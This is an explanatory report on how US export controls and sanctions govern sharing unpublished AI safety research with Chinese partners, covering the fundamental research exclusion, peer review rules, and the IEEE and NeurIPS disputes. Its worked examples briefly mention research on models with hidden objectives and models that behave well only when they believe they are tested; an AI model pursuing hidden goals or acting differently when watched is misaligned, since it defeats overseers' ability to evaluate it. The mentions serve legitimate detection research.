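These lists have different legal effects, although people often call them all "blacklists". The table compares how each list affects an American who wants to share unpublished EAR99 safety material or provide a service.

| List | Run by | Sending unpublished EAR99 material | Providing a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | Ordinarily needs a BIS licence | Not banned as such, but any technology passed on may need a licence |
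| SDN List | Treasury | Generally banned without Treasury permission; some entries also trigger BIS licensing | Generally banned without Treasury permission |
| Chinese military companies list ("1260H") | Pentagon | No licence needed because of this list | Not banned by this list |

The Pentagon list mainly affects military contracting. It restricts Pentagon contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, indirect purchases of their products and services (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba has been on the list since 8 June 2026 (The Business Times, *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*).

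In October 2026 a federal judge blocked a related restriction that had kept the Pentagon from dealing with companies whose lobbyists also worked for Alibaba, but left Alibaba on the Pentagon's list. The list doesn't stop an American safety researcher from sending Alibaba an EAR99 method, although an employer that hopes to sell to the Defense Department may refuse to let her.

Organisations that misjudge what a listing requires can end up excluding people from ordinary scientific work. Listings caused disputes over peer review at the engineering society IEEE in 2019 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

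### Whether the listings are justified

The government argues that American technology should not help build the Chinese military. When BIS listed BAAI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries". This concern can extend to safety research, because a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful to an army. A licence requirement lets officials review each transfer beforehand, while published science still reaches the listed firm.

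Critics object that BIS gives the public very little to check its judgement against. Its sentence about Zhipu makes an accusation without giving evidence. The committee may have seen strong classified evidence, and publishing it could expose sources. But outsiders can't tell a well-supported listing from a weak one, and safety researchers don't know which of a firm's teams or projects worried the government.

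Delays to other listings make the list an even poorer guide to risk. If the Reuters report is right, officials approved DeepSeek for listing and then left it off for diplomatic reasons. In June 2026, an American therefore needed a licence to send an unpublished EAR99 test to BAAI, but not to send the same test to DeepSeek unless they knew of a prohibited use. People who want stricter controls and people who want more cooperation both dislike this. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

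The best evidence that listings discourage useful work is BIS's own account of the standards groups. BIS concluded that keeping Americans in those groups was worth the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed firms. The case is only partly comparable to AI safety, because BIS was trying to protect American leadership in standards, not to make Chinese products safer. But it shows that companies can withdraw from work that the law allows, and that BIS will write an exception when it decides the loss is large enough.

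BIS could do the same for safety without removing anyone from the list. It already sets the review policy for each entry, so it could promise case-by-case review for unpublished safety tests and keep its presumption of denial for everything else. Deciding what counts as a safety test would be difficult, since developers can also use some tests to train dangerous abilities.

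## Joint university research and the fundamental research exclusion

Researchers who work together share most of their information before they publish anything, including unfinished code, training logs and discussions of odd results on calls. Most of this doesn't count as published, but a second exclusion, for fundamental research, can cover it. An American university can therefore often do this kind of work with a Chinese one without a licence.

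### From NSDD-189 to section 734.8

President Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed using the directive's exact definition in the EAR, but asked for views on a shorter one. Thirteen commenters generally favoured something shorter, and seven wanted to keep the directive's wording. BIS chose a short version in 2016, dropping the words "basic" and "applied" because they added layers of interpretation without changing the outcome.

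The current text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". BIS first proposed the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected, mostly because they found it vague.

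One of BIS's technical advisory committees suggested adding mathematics to the definition of fundamental research. The addition makes clear that the definition can cover theoretical safety work, such as a proof that a certain kind of test can't rule out deception.

The addition of software probably matters more to AI researchers. BIS's draft excluded only "technology", and 32 commenters objected that this was too narrow because researchers may write their findings in ordinary language or in computer code. Under the draft, the EAR could have covered the program a joint team used to run a test but not the team's unpublished description of the test.

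Research that meets the definition qualifies for the exclusion only if the researchers also intend to publish the results. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

BIS also presumes that university research is fundamental unless the facts show that it doesn't meet the criteria in section 734.8. A contract that lets a sponsor suppress the results is enough to rebut the presumption.

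The EAR are stricter than NSDD-189 in one respect. A commenter on BIS's 2015 draft argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS called this incorrect and said it could also control unclassified technology. A researcher therefore can't rely on NSDD-189 alone and has to meet the conditions in section 734.8.

### Results and inputs

The exclusion covers technology and software that "arises during, or results from" fundamental research. The words "arises during" mean that it also covers what partners share day to day, including failed experiments and early versions of code.

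The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover controlled material that someone supplies for the research. If a company lends a university an unreleased model, the team's findings about the model may not be subject to the EAR, but the model still is. The same is true of the company's private code or its notes on how it trained the model.

BIS first proposed a longer note on inputs, with an exception for those that came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters said the note arbitrarily narrowed the research that NSDD-189 protected, and BIS replaced it with a simpler one without the exception. The omission shouldn't matter much, because the note applies only to material that is subject to the EAR, and a team's earlier results aren't subject to the EAR if the team still intends to publish them.

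A company can also give researchers unpublished information without making it subject to the EAR, if it lets them publish the information. Section 734.7 treats information as published when someone submits it "to researchers conducting fundamental research" and intends it to become public if accepted for publication. The same section also covers submissions to co-authors and journal editors.

The clause reflects an answer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in the Supplement it removed in 2016. In question D(2), a company wanted to share proprietary information with an American university group that included a Chinese national, and couldn't guarantee that he wouldn't see it. BIS answered that the company needed no licence if the arrangement didn't let it withhold any of that information from publication. If the company and the researchers had agreed not to publish, the company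 would have to obtain a licence or qualify for a licence exception before the transfer.

According to the answer to question D(1), an American researcher didn't need a licence to have a foreign graduate student work in his laboratory if the student's research was fundamental. But a professor who gives the student a sponsor's secret source code is releasing an input to the research, and has to consider whether the deemed export rule applies to that code.

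The fundamental research exclusion never covers hardware. Two commenters asked BIS to exclude physical items that result from fundamental research, and BIS refused because the policy reasons for the exclusion apply only to technology and software. An American university shipping a server to its Chinese partner must check the server against the control list, even if both universities will publish everything they learn from using it.

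### Reviews before publication

Sponsors often want to read a paper before it is published. Section 734.8 allows a sponsor to check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor provided. It also allows a review to protect patent rights, if the review delays publication only temporarily. Federal laboratories can use their own review systems.

Research can lose the exclusion if a sponsor can withhold the results themselves. In question D(7), a researcher had agreed to let a corporate sponsor review any paper. BIS answered that the research would stop being fundamental if the sponsor used the review to consider keeping the new results as trade secrets, even if it would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to do so. BIS said the main consideration was "the actual and intended openness of research results".

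Delaying publication doesn't by itself end the exclusion. BIS's 2015 draft required researchers to be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS removed those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content. A joint team can therefore save its results for next year's conference without bringing them under the EAR.

Whether the exclusion covers a result can change during a project. If the researchers accept a limit on publication, the exclusion doesn't apply until the limit expires or the sponsor removes it. If a team is free to publish but later decides to keep part of its work proprietary, that part becomes subject to the EAR. A team should therefore record when it made such decisions, because sending the same result to a Chinese company could need a licence at one point in the project and not at another.

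A paper that researchers voluntarily submit for government review counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with that review. Federally funded work may come with specific security controls, such as an agency's right to block a paper or a ban on foreign participants. Work under such controls qualifies for the exclusion only when the researchers have satisfied them and are free to publish. A general reminder in the grant that export laws exist isn't a specific control.

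### When a company decides case by case

BIS said in its answer to question D(8) that AI companies can do fundamental research too, because the type of research and the freedom to publish it matter more than where it takes place. Two other answers explain how this applies to employees.

In D(9), a researcher working on high-powered lasers at a company's central laboratory had to submit her results for review before publishing them. She wanted to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. BIS said she probably needed a licence, unless the company reviewed her results only to protect its patents and the proprietary information it had given her. In D(10), the company had already cleared the results, but the researcher hadn't yet published them. BIS said they weren't subject to the EAR if she was free to release all of them "without restriction or delay".

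Section 734.8 now leads to much the same results. Under it, whether research counts as intended for publication depends on whether the researchers are free to publish it, and there is no separate test for companies.

Suppose an American AI company has a team that studies what happens inside its models. The team publishes many papers, but a committee reads each one first and can keep it secret if it would help a competitor. The team's work isn't fundamental research while the committee can still block its publication. If a researcher explains a method to a professor in Beijing in March, before the committee has cleared it, she is exporting technology that is subject to the EAR. If the committee clears the method in May, she can explain it again without an EAR licence, even though the paper won't appear until July.

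The clearance has to cover everything she shares. If the committee approves the paper but removes an appendix, the appendix remains controlled. If the approval takes effect only after the company launches a related product, it probably doesn't help until then, because the company is still restricting the results for commercial reasons.

The company could give the team more freedom by promising in advance to let it publish all its results, and by limiting the committee's review to patents and information the company supplied. The company could then no longer keep a valuable discovery to itself. Few companies are likely to accept this for a team that works on their best models, though it might suit a small group that tests models already on the market.

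A company may want to hold back a paper because it would teach people how to defeat a safeguard, but section 734.8 doesn't list review for this purpose among those it permits. A lawyer could argue that the definition of fundamental research refers only to restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and that preventing misuse is neither. But the researchers must also be free to publish "without restriction", so a company that can block a paper on safety grounds should treat the work as controlled until it clears the paper for publication.

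Research that loses the exclusion doesn't always need a licence, since most unpublished AI safety methods are EAR99. The exclusion matters most when the Chinese partner is on the Entity List or the research involves a listed technology.

### One project with two models

Suppose researchers at an American university and a Chinese university want to detect hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues while appearing to pursue the ones its developers intended. They train several copies of a model to have hidden objectives, then test whether their methods can find these objectives without using any information about what they are.

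The two groups download an open-weight model with a standard open-source licence. They agree to publish all their results, and no sponsor can block publication. The weights are outside the EAR because they are published. The groups' new code, experimental notes and discussions of the results on video calls are also outside the EAR because they arise during fundamental research.

The altered copies of the model also count as results, as long as the groups intend to release them. If they decide that one copy is too dangerous to release, the American group's version of it becomes subject to the EAR from then on. The exclusion still covers the rest of the project.

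An AI company may lend an unreleased model, under a confidentiality agreement, to an American university group working with a Chinese group. The weights and the company's training notes are inputs to the research, so the American group can't treat them as covered by the fundamental research exclusion. Giving the Chinese group a password to download them would need the same authorisation as sending them.

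The company might instead let the Chinese group query the model over the internet without receiving the weights. Because the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated access to certain models as an export, the company would need to check whether it had received a similar letter.

The agreement determines whether the findings about the new model are excluded. If the company can check the draft only for its own confidential information and for patentable inventions, the findings are still intended for publication. The American group can then discuss a detection score with its Chinese partner before the paper is ready, provided it doesn't reveal the company's secrets. If the company can block publication of that score, the score is no longer a result of fundamental research, and any technology or software from this part of the project is subject to the EAR.

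The agreement might define "confidential information" to include everything the university learns by testing the model. A routine check for confidential information would then let the company suppress the findings. Section 734.8 permits a sponsor to protect information it "has furnished to the researchers", and the company didn't furnish the university's own test results.

The table assumes that all the unpublished software and know-how is EAR99, that the American group knows of no prohibited use, and that the listed university's entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

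| What the American group shares | Chinese university not on the Entity List | Chinese university on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished code and results from the open-weight model | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| An altered model that the groups decided not to release | Ordinarily no licence | Licence needed |
| The company's unreleased weights or training notes | Ordinarily no EAR licence, but the agreement may forbid it | Licence needed |
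| Findings about the company's model, if it can check only for patents and its own information | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Technical findings about the company's model, if it can withhold them | Ordinarily no EAR licence, but the agreement may forbid it | Licence needed |

A listed university can therefore be a full partner in the first part of the project. The second part is much harder to manage, because an American researcher who explains why a detection method failed may end up describing how the company built the model. She would need a licence to share that with a listed university. The American university could reduce the risk by keeping people who know the company's secrets off the joint calls, or by finishing the joint work before it accepts the company's model.

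### How often the two countries work together

Bucknall and colleagues based their finding about China's lead in co-authorship since 2017 on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker*, a public database of AI research, patents and investment. They counted a paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain once for China and once for Britain. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their evidence for China's lead stops in 2022.

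The tracker's figures on joint research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, which classifies papers by where their authors work, not by their nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen and an American who both work at New York University wouldn't count as international. The data also omit many papers in Chinese.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. About 30 percent had authors at American organisations and 12 percent had authors at Chinese ones. These figures define "AI safety" very broadly. The observatory trained a machine learning model to find anything close to the subject, and it warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong papers. A count this broad can show that the two countries work together on safety-related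 subjects, but not how often they work on something as specific as hidden objectives.

More recent studies cover other parts of AI research. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe 2017 to 2021 as the peak of international collaboration and 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". The best evidence of China's lead as a partner in safety research therefore covers the years before most of this split.

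Figures from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggest that joint work hasn't collapsed. Knight, a journalist at WIRED, used OpenAI's Codex to analyse the 2025 papers and found collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories in 141 of 5,290. In 2024 it was 134 of 4,497, so the share fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 percent. These papers cover all of AI, not just safety, and a single year's change is too small to establish a trend.

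The ranking is different for research on bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 29 joint US papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. These numbers are small, and bias is only one part of what the observatory calls safety, but they show that China's position depends on which subject is counted.

None of these studies measures the effect of the EAR. A joint paper shows that two groups worked together, but there is no similar record of projects that university lawyers stopped. Some papers come from researchers who never needed the exclusion because they used only published material.

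### Rules that apply even when the EAR do not

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues note in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that several policies discourage AI scientists in each country from working with the other. A researcher may face these barriers even if everything she wants to share is outside the EAR.

Grant conditions can restrict sharing that the EAR allows. In BIS's old questions and answers, a researcher's Energy Department grant required the department to clear her paper before publication. BIS said that sending the paper to a foreign journal wasn't subject to the EAR, but that publishing it in breach of the grant could bring civil or criminal penalties under other laws. In another example, a Defense Department contract gave the department ninety days to review papers and required its approval for any foreign nationals on the project.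 A professor with a contract like that would need approval before adding a Chinese researcher, even to study a model that anyone can download.

Universities have their own checks. Bucknall and colleagues report that academics working with people in rival countries typically have to consider how others could misuse the research and whether their partners have military links. They may also have to check partners against sanctions lists. A university can turn down a project on these grounds even if the Chinese partner isn't on any list. It can also refuse a company's money if the contract would let the company suppress results, because the project could then lose the fundamental research exclusion.

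The Chinese university must also follow Chinese law. Wagner and Lindblad wrote in *AI Safety in China* in October 2026 that new Chinese export controls on AI were not the end of open-weight releases. Section 734.8 does not protect the Chinese group from those controls if it sends unpublished code to its American partner.

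## Drafts, co-authors and peer review

Authors share a paper with other people well before it is public. A co-author in Beijing may rewrite a section, a journal may send the manuscript to reviewers, or a conference committee may read and reject it. Section 734.7(a)(5) of the EAR treats the paper as published at this stage if the authors intend to make it public and the recipient is in one of the groups the clause lists.

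### What the clause covers

The clause applies to the "submission" of a manuscript, presentation, dataset, formula, image, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge". According to CustomsMobile's copy, the sender must intend the material to become public "if accepted" for publication or presentation. The permitted recipients are:

- co-authors, editors and reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications, whether American or foreign
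- researchers conducting fundamental research
- organisers of open conferences and other open gatherings

Most university papers are already protected without the clause. If the authors are free to publish and intend to, the fundamental research exclusion covers their drafts, no matter who reads them. The clause matters more for material that didn't start as open research. For example, an engineer at an American AI company might write an article about a monitoring tool that the company built as a trade secret and has now decided to describe publicly. Her work on the tool may never have been fundamental research, but the clause still lets her send the article to a journal with foreign reviewers.

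The wording fits journals better than it fits AI research. Many safety papers go straight to arXiv or a company's website, where no editor accepts them in the usual sense. A lawyer could argue that a co-author of such a paper still counts as a co-author under the rule, and that the intention to publish is even clearer because nobody can reject the paper. I think that is right, but the text refers to information that will become public "if accepted", and a cautious author can avoid the question by posting the paper before sharing it more widely.

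### Five drafts

Suppose an American researcher has drafted a paper on detecting models that behave well only when they think someone is testing them. The draft is unpublished and classified as EAR99. To isolate the effect of the clause, suppose also that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply.

| What she sends, and to whom | Does section 734.7(a)(5) cover it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
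| The draft, to a co-author at a Chinese university | Yes, if the authors intend to publish | Clear from the text |
| The draft, to a co-author at a listed firm | Yes, on the same condition | Clear from the text, for a genuine co-author |
| The draft, to a Chinese company researcher for comments only | Possibly | Interpretation |
| A draft that her employer may still withhold | Probably not | Interpretation |
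| Code or data that the authors never mean to release | No | Clear from the text |

**The university co-author.** The clause expressly includes foreign co-authors, so it doesn't matter whether the university is on the Entity List. People don't usually "submit" a draft to a co-author, but "submission" must include the ordinary exchange of drafts, or the reference to co-authors would have no effect. It probably doesn't cover every message between the two, though. A private note on how to run the test on the co-author's computers, for example, isn't part of the paper and may not be intended for publication.

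The clause applies regardless of a co-author's employer, so a draft shared with a co-author at a listed firm counts as published, and the Entity List doesn't restrict it. He does have to be a real co-author. Adding an engineer's name to a finished paper so that he can read it early would give BIS reason to question whether he is one.

His employer, the listed firm, could also create a problem if it can block the paper, because the American may want to publish it but can't be sure that she will. She could agree with him at the start that the other authors may publish their own work even if his employer makes him withdraw.

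A company researcher in Hangzhou who only comments on a draft isn't a co-author, and she probably isn't a reviewer either, since "reviewers" most naturally means people who review for a publication. She might still be a researcher "conducting fundamental research", because some company scientists are free to publish their work. It is unclear from the clause whether she must need the draft for that research or only be doing such research.

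The history supports the narrower reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this group in 2016 while rewriting its rule on information that companies give researchers to work with, not while discussing favours between colleagues. An author could still argue that the listed routes are only examples, but that argument is weak for a private email, which the public can't get.

If the commenter's company is unlisted, the author ordinarily needs no licence, because the draft is EAR99. If the company is listed, the author should put the paper online before asking for comments.

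The clause doesn't specify whose intention to publish counts. An author may be determined to publish a draft when her company hasn't decided whether to release it. The clause allows for publication to depend on acceptance by a journal or conference, but not on an employer's approval.

BIS has long applied a similar rule to information that companies give to university researchers. That information stays subject to the EAR if the company can withhold it from publication. The best counterargument is that a company that approves nearly every paper intends to publish this one. I wouldn't rely on that argument for a draft going to a listed firm, especially since company researchers face the same problem under the fundamental research exclusion.

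**Code or data that will stay private.** The clause covers datasets and algorithms only if the authors intend to make them public. Attaching a private program to a public paper doesn't make the program published. This can be a problem for authors who upload code so that reviewers can check their results. Reviewers are often anonymous, so the authors may not know if one of them works for Huawei. If they plan to keep the code private, they are offering unpublished software to someone they can't screen. They need to decide before uploading the code whether they will release it.

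It is less clear whether model weights qualify. They aren't named on the list, but "some other representation of knowledge" may be broad enough to cover them, and BIS classified weights as technology in its repealed control. Authors who will release a small test model with their paper can reasonably argue that they may send it to a foreign co-author a month before publication.

### Showing intention, and losing it

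Section 734.7 doesn't specify how to prove an intention to publish. Good evidence includes a submission receipt, an employer's written approval, or an agreement among the authors about which code and data will be released with the paper. An indefinite confidentiality agreement is evidence against such an intention. A request not to circulate a draft before the conference is less of a problem, because it ends when the paper appears.

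If a journal rejects a paper, the exclusion still covers what the authors have already sent. The words "if accepted" only make sense if a manuscript's status doesn't depend on the journal's decision. Authors who revise the paper for another journal still intend to publish it, so they can keep sharing it with their co-authors.

If researchers give up on publishing a rejected paper, the clause won't cover any further copies they send, because they no longer plan to make it public. Posting the manuscript online would solve this, since the rule has no quality requirement.

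If the authors share a dataset in April, intending to release it, and decide in June that it is too dangerous to release, the April transfer should likewise remain lawful. BIS has taken that position on results withheld from fundamental research, and the same reasoning applies here. The EAR's text doesn't settle what the Chinese co-author may do with the copy he already has. If he forwards it to a listed firm in July, BIS could argue that the dataset is now unpublished American technology, and he could answer that it was outside the EAR when he received it.

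Authors get no protection by pretending that they intend to publish. If a researcher marks a file "for submission" but plans to keep it secret, sending it abroad still counts as exporting an unpublished file.

### IEEE and the Huawei reviewers

The engineering society IEEE, which is incorporated in New York, had to apply these rules quickly in 2019. After BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates that May, IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers.

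Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* quotes IEEE's explanation of 29 May that it believed the rules barred Huawei staff from "certain activities that are not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review. The worry was understandable, because reviewers read confidential manuscripts. But the EAR had contained a clause expressly allowing submissions to foreign reviewers since 2016, and that clause would be pointless if it applied only to manuscripts that were already public.

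The next day, the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computer science, said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

Moura (2019) announced on 2 June, in *A message from the IEEE President*, that the IEEE was lifting its restrictions on editorial work and peer review. It did so because the Commerce Department had clarified how the export rules applied to publishing, according to a statement reposted by Lanka Business News. Employees of Huawei and its affiliates could again serve as reviewers and editors.

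In guidance issued the same day, IEEE (2019) extended this beyond Huawei to the staff of every organisation on the Entity List and to people those organisations directly fund. They could submit articles, review and edit other people's articles, and speak at conferences open to the interested public. IEEE volunteers could also review and edit their articles.

That last permission goes a little further than the text of section 734.7(a)(5), which covers a manuscript sent to a reviewer. The comments sent back to the author may include technical advice that the reviewer never plans to publish. An American who tells a Huawei author how to repair a faulty experiment is arguably giving him unpublished technology. IEEE treated normal reviewing as allowed, and that seems a safe reading after its exchange with Commerce. That reading wouldn't cover a reviewer who sends the author her own private test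 program.

IEEE also barred staff of listed organisations from technical mailing lists unless the lists were open or had a public archive. It left questions about private conversations to each person's own lawyer.

### NeurIPS and the wrong list

The 2019 dispute was about export controls, while a similar dispute involving NeurIPS in March 2026 was about Treasury Department sanctions.

The California non-profit foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook for authors on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written that week, preserves the original wording. The foundation said that American law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It would therefore not accept or publish their papers.

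The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. The tool covers the SDN List of blocked persons as well as milder lists. One of these names companies that the government connects with China's military industry, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. According to the same analysis, that list only bars Americans from trading the companies' securities, which has nothing to do with reviewing their papers. The Wire China also found the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk in the database.

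Baptista reported for Reuters that this expanded an earlier policy that had excluded only organisations on the SDN List. Taken literally, the handbook and its link meant that Huawei's researchers could no longer submit.

The CCF responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop working for it, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. Some researchers outside China joined the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said she wouldn't referee papers for NeurIPS that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion,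 apology*.

In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, a larger body, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), ended funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said that applicants for CAST projects could no longer present papers from the conference as their representative work.

NeurIPS reversed itself later that day, four days after the handbook appeared. It apologised, changed the link and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The explanation was still on its website on 30 November, including the statement that there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations" (NeurIPS, 2026).

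NeurIPS's current policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes people and organisations on the SDN List, and anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The foundation will consider papers from institutions in the "Non-SDN" category, so being on the Entity List or the securities list doesn't disqualify an institution. The policy doesn't define affiliation, so a university scientist with a part-time post at a blocked company might be turned away, even though her university is on no list.

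Much of the press coverage confused the SDN List with the Entity List. *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relayed a claim by the Chinese magazine Caixin that Huawei and SenseTime were on the SDN List. Another report on the same site said it was the Entity List. The difference matters because the corrected policy would still exclude Huawei's researchers if the company were on the SDN List.

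### Whether Treasury treats peer review as a service

The EAR mostly do not restrict services, even when the customer is a listed firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security named two exceptions in 2016, one for certain work on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons, and one for servicing items involved in a violation. Editing a Huawei researcher's grammar is a service that transfers no technology.

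Treasury sanctions can prohibit helping a blocked company with a paper. For example, a blocked Chinese company might submit a paper that it has already posted on arXiv. The paper is outside the EAR, but an American journal could still violate the sanctions by editing it, if editing is a prohibited service. Section 734.7(a)(5) of the EAR is no defence, because it only affects what the Commerce Department controls.

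OFAC once treated editing as such a service, but it reversed that ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter. The ruling would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under a trade embargo. The reversal let IEEE continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) adds that OFAC still regarded substantial rewriting, or writing a paper together, as possibly prohibited. The digest also repeats the mistake about Huawei, so its claim about OFAC needs checking against the agency's own documents. If the claim is right, co-authors face more risk under sanctions than reviewers do, whereas the EAR clause treats them alike.

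The 2004 decision dealt with authors in embargoed countries, and OFAC might not take the same view of a person or company it has blocked by name. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. It identifies the closest case as a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences, provided no money changed hands and nobody gave them technical assistance. Reviewers suggest experiments and point out errors, which looks more like assistance than letting someone speak at a conference does.

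Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", such as finished articles. On that analysis, the exemption protects completed work but may not protect help in producing it. NeurIPS's position is therefore cautious but defensible. The foundation's statement that the law "strictly" prohibits reviewing is harder to defend, because OFAC has allowed reviewing in one setting and nobody has tested the question in this one.

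Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the handbook could have said whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption. If they had tried and failed, saying so would have let authors know that the government had considered the question. Other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. Holding the meeting abroad isn't enough, since the 2026 conference was already due to take place in Sydney and the foundation running it was still American.

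### Chinese participation after the reversal

CAST softened its measures after the apology but didn't withdraw them. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reports CAST's clarification on 31 March that researchers were free to submit to NeurIPS and to attend with money from elsewhere. Papers from 2025 and earlier would still count in its project applications. Researchers with 2026 papers could ask the relevant national society to assess their work, and CAST would follow the society's decision.

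Some researchers were already reluctant to submit to NeurIPS. A Chinese scientist who had helped run its reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers wouldn't submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places under different constraints. National bodies, including CAST, had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those events more competitive. These accounts come from a few people in the weeks before the deadline, so we can't tell from them how many papers NeurIPS lost.

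The conference opened in Sydney on 6 December, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Figures by country for the 2026 papers don't appear to be public yet. The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in NeurIPS papers in 2025, while *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at roughly 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers. Those figures are hard to reconcile, and comparing 2025 figures from one source with 2026 figures from another could show a sharp fall or rise that didn't happen.

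Chinese institutions were still represented at NeurIPS 2026. The organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University, and one of the chairs of the evaluations and datasets track is from Ant Group. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Tie-Yan Liu of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy was one of 13 invited speakers. By its count, he was the first scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an individual invited talk at the main venue. But organisers choose speakers and committee members, so their presence is weak evidence of whether ordinary authors stayed away.

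The CCF may not have carried out its threat. In late May, *NeurIPS 2026* on myhuiban, a private conference directory, still gave NeurIPS the CCF's top rating, but such directories can be out of date.

The CCF downgraded IJCAI, an older international AI conference, before its 2026 meeting, which gives a hint of how much such ratings matter. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that the downgrade didn't make Chinese researchers submit fewer papers, but that visa problems kept authors from attending. NeurIPS differs because CAST also cut its funding and some researchers feared for their reputations. CAST has not decided how to treat NeurIPS papers from 2027 onwards.

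## Closed workshops, private conversations and technical help

Anyone who registers for a conference like NeurIPS can hear the talks and repeat them to a colleague in Beijing. But American and Chinese safety researchers also hold closed meetings, email each other, fix code and sometimes work in each other's laboratories. An American who does these things may share unpublished information, so she needs to know which parts of it the EAR control.

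### When a meeting counts as open

Presenting technology at an open event is one way to publish it. In the eCFR, the government's online copy of the rules, *§ 734.7 Published* (as of 13 August 2026) requires "unlimited distribution" at a conference, meeting, seminar, trade show or exhibition that is "generally accessible to the interested public". So interested people must be able to attend and be free to pass on what they hear.

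Before 2016, the rule was more specific about who could attend. An event's openness depended on whether all technically qualified members of the public were eligible, according to an old copy of the rule on ChanRobles, a legal website. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave examples in questions and answers that are no longer part of the regulations.

In its answer to question B(1), BIS treated an invitation-only conference as open. A scientist planned to give a paper there on a controlled subject, and some of the guests were foreign. Scientists in the field could apply to attend, and the organisers invited those they judged to be the leading researchers. Guests could take notes but not make recordings. Under B(2), the conference would not have been open if the organisers had banned note-taking. Under B(3), they could charge a fee if it was reasonably related to costs and reflected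 an intention that all interested and technically qualified people should be able to attend.

The answer about notes fits the current rule best. An organiser who bans notes is trying to stop the content from spreading, which is hard to reconcile with unlimited distribution. The current rule may even be stricter than the old answer, B(2). A meeting where guests may take notes but must promise not to show them to anyone arguably satisfies B(2) but fails the current rule.

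Whether the invitation-only conference still qualifies is less certain. "The interested public" sounds like a larger group than the leading researchers in a field, and a lawyer could argue that organisers who reject most applicants haven't made their event generally accessible. But the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that its new definition kept the same scope, and its guidance still lets organisers select people for technical competence. Some institutions also still use the old language. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that material released at an "open conference" is published.

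The better reading is that a selective conference still qualifies if any competent person can apply and the organisers choose on scientific grounds. A workshop doesn't qualify if its organiser just invites 30 people he knows, because nobody else could apply.

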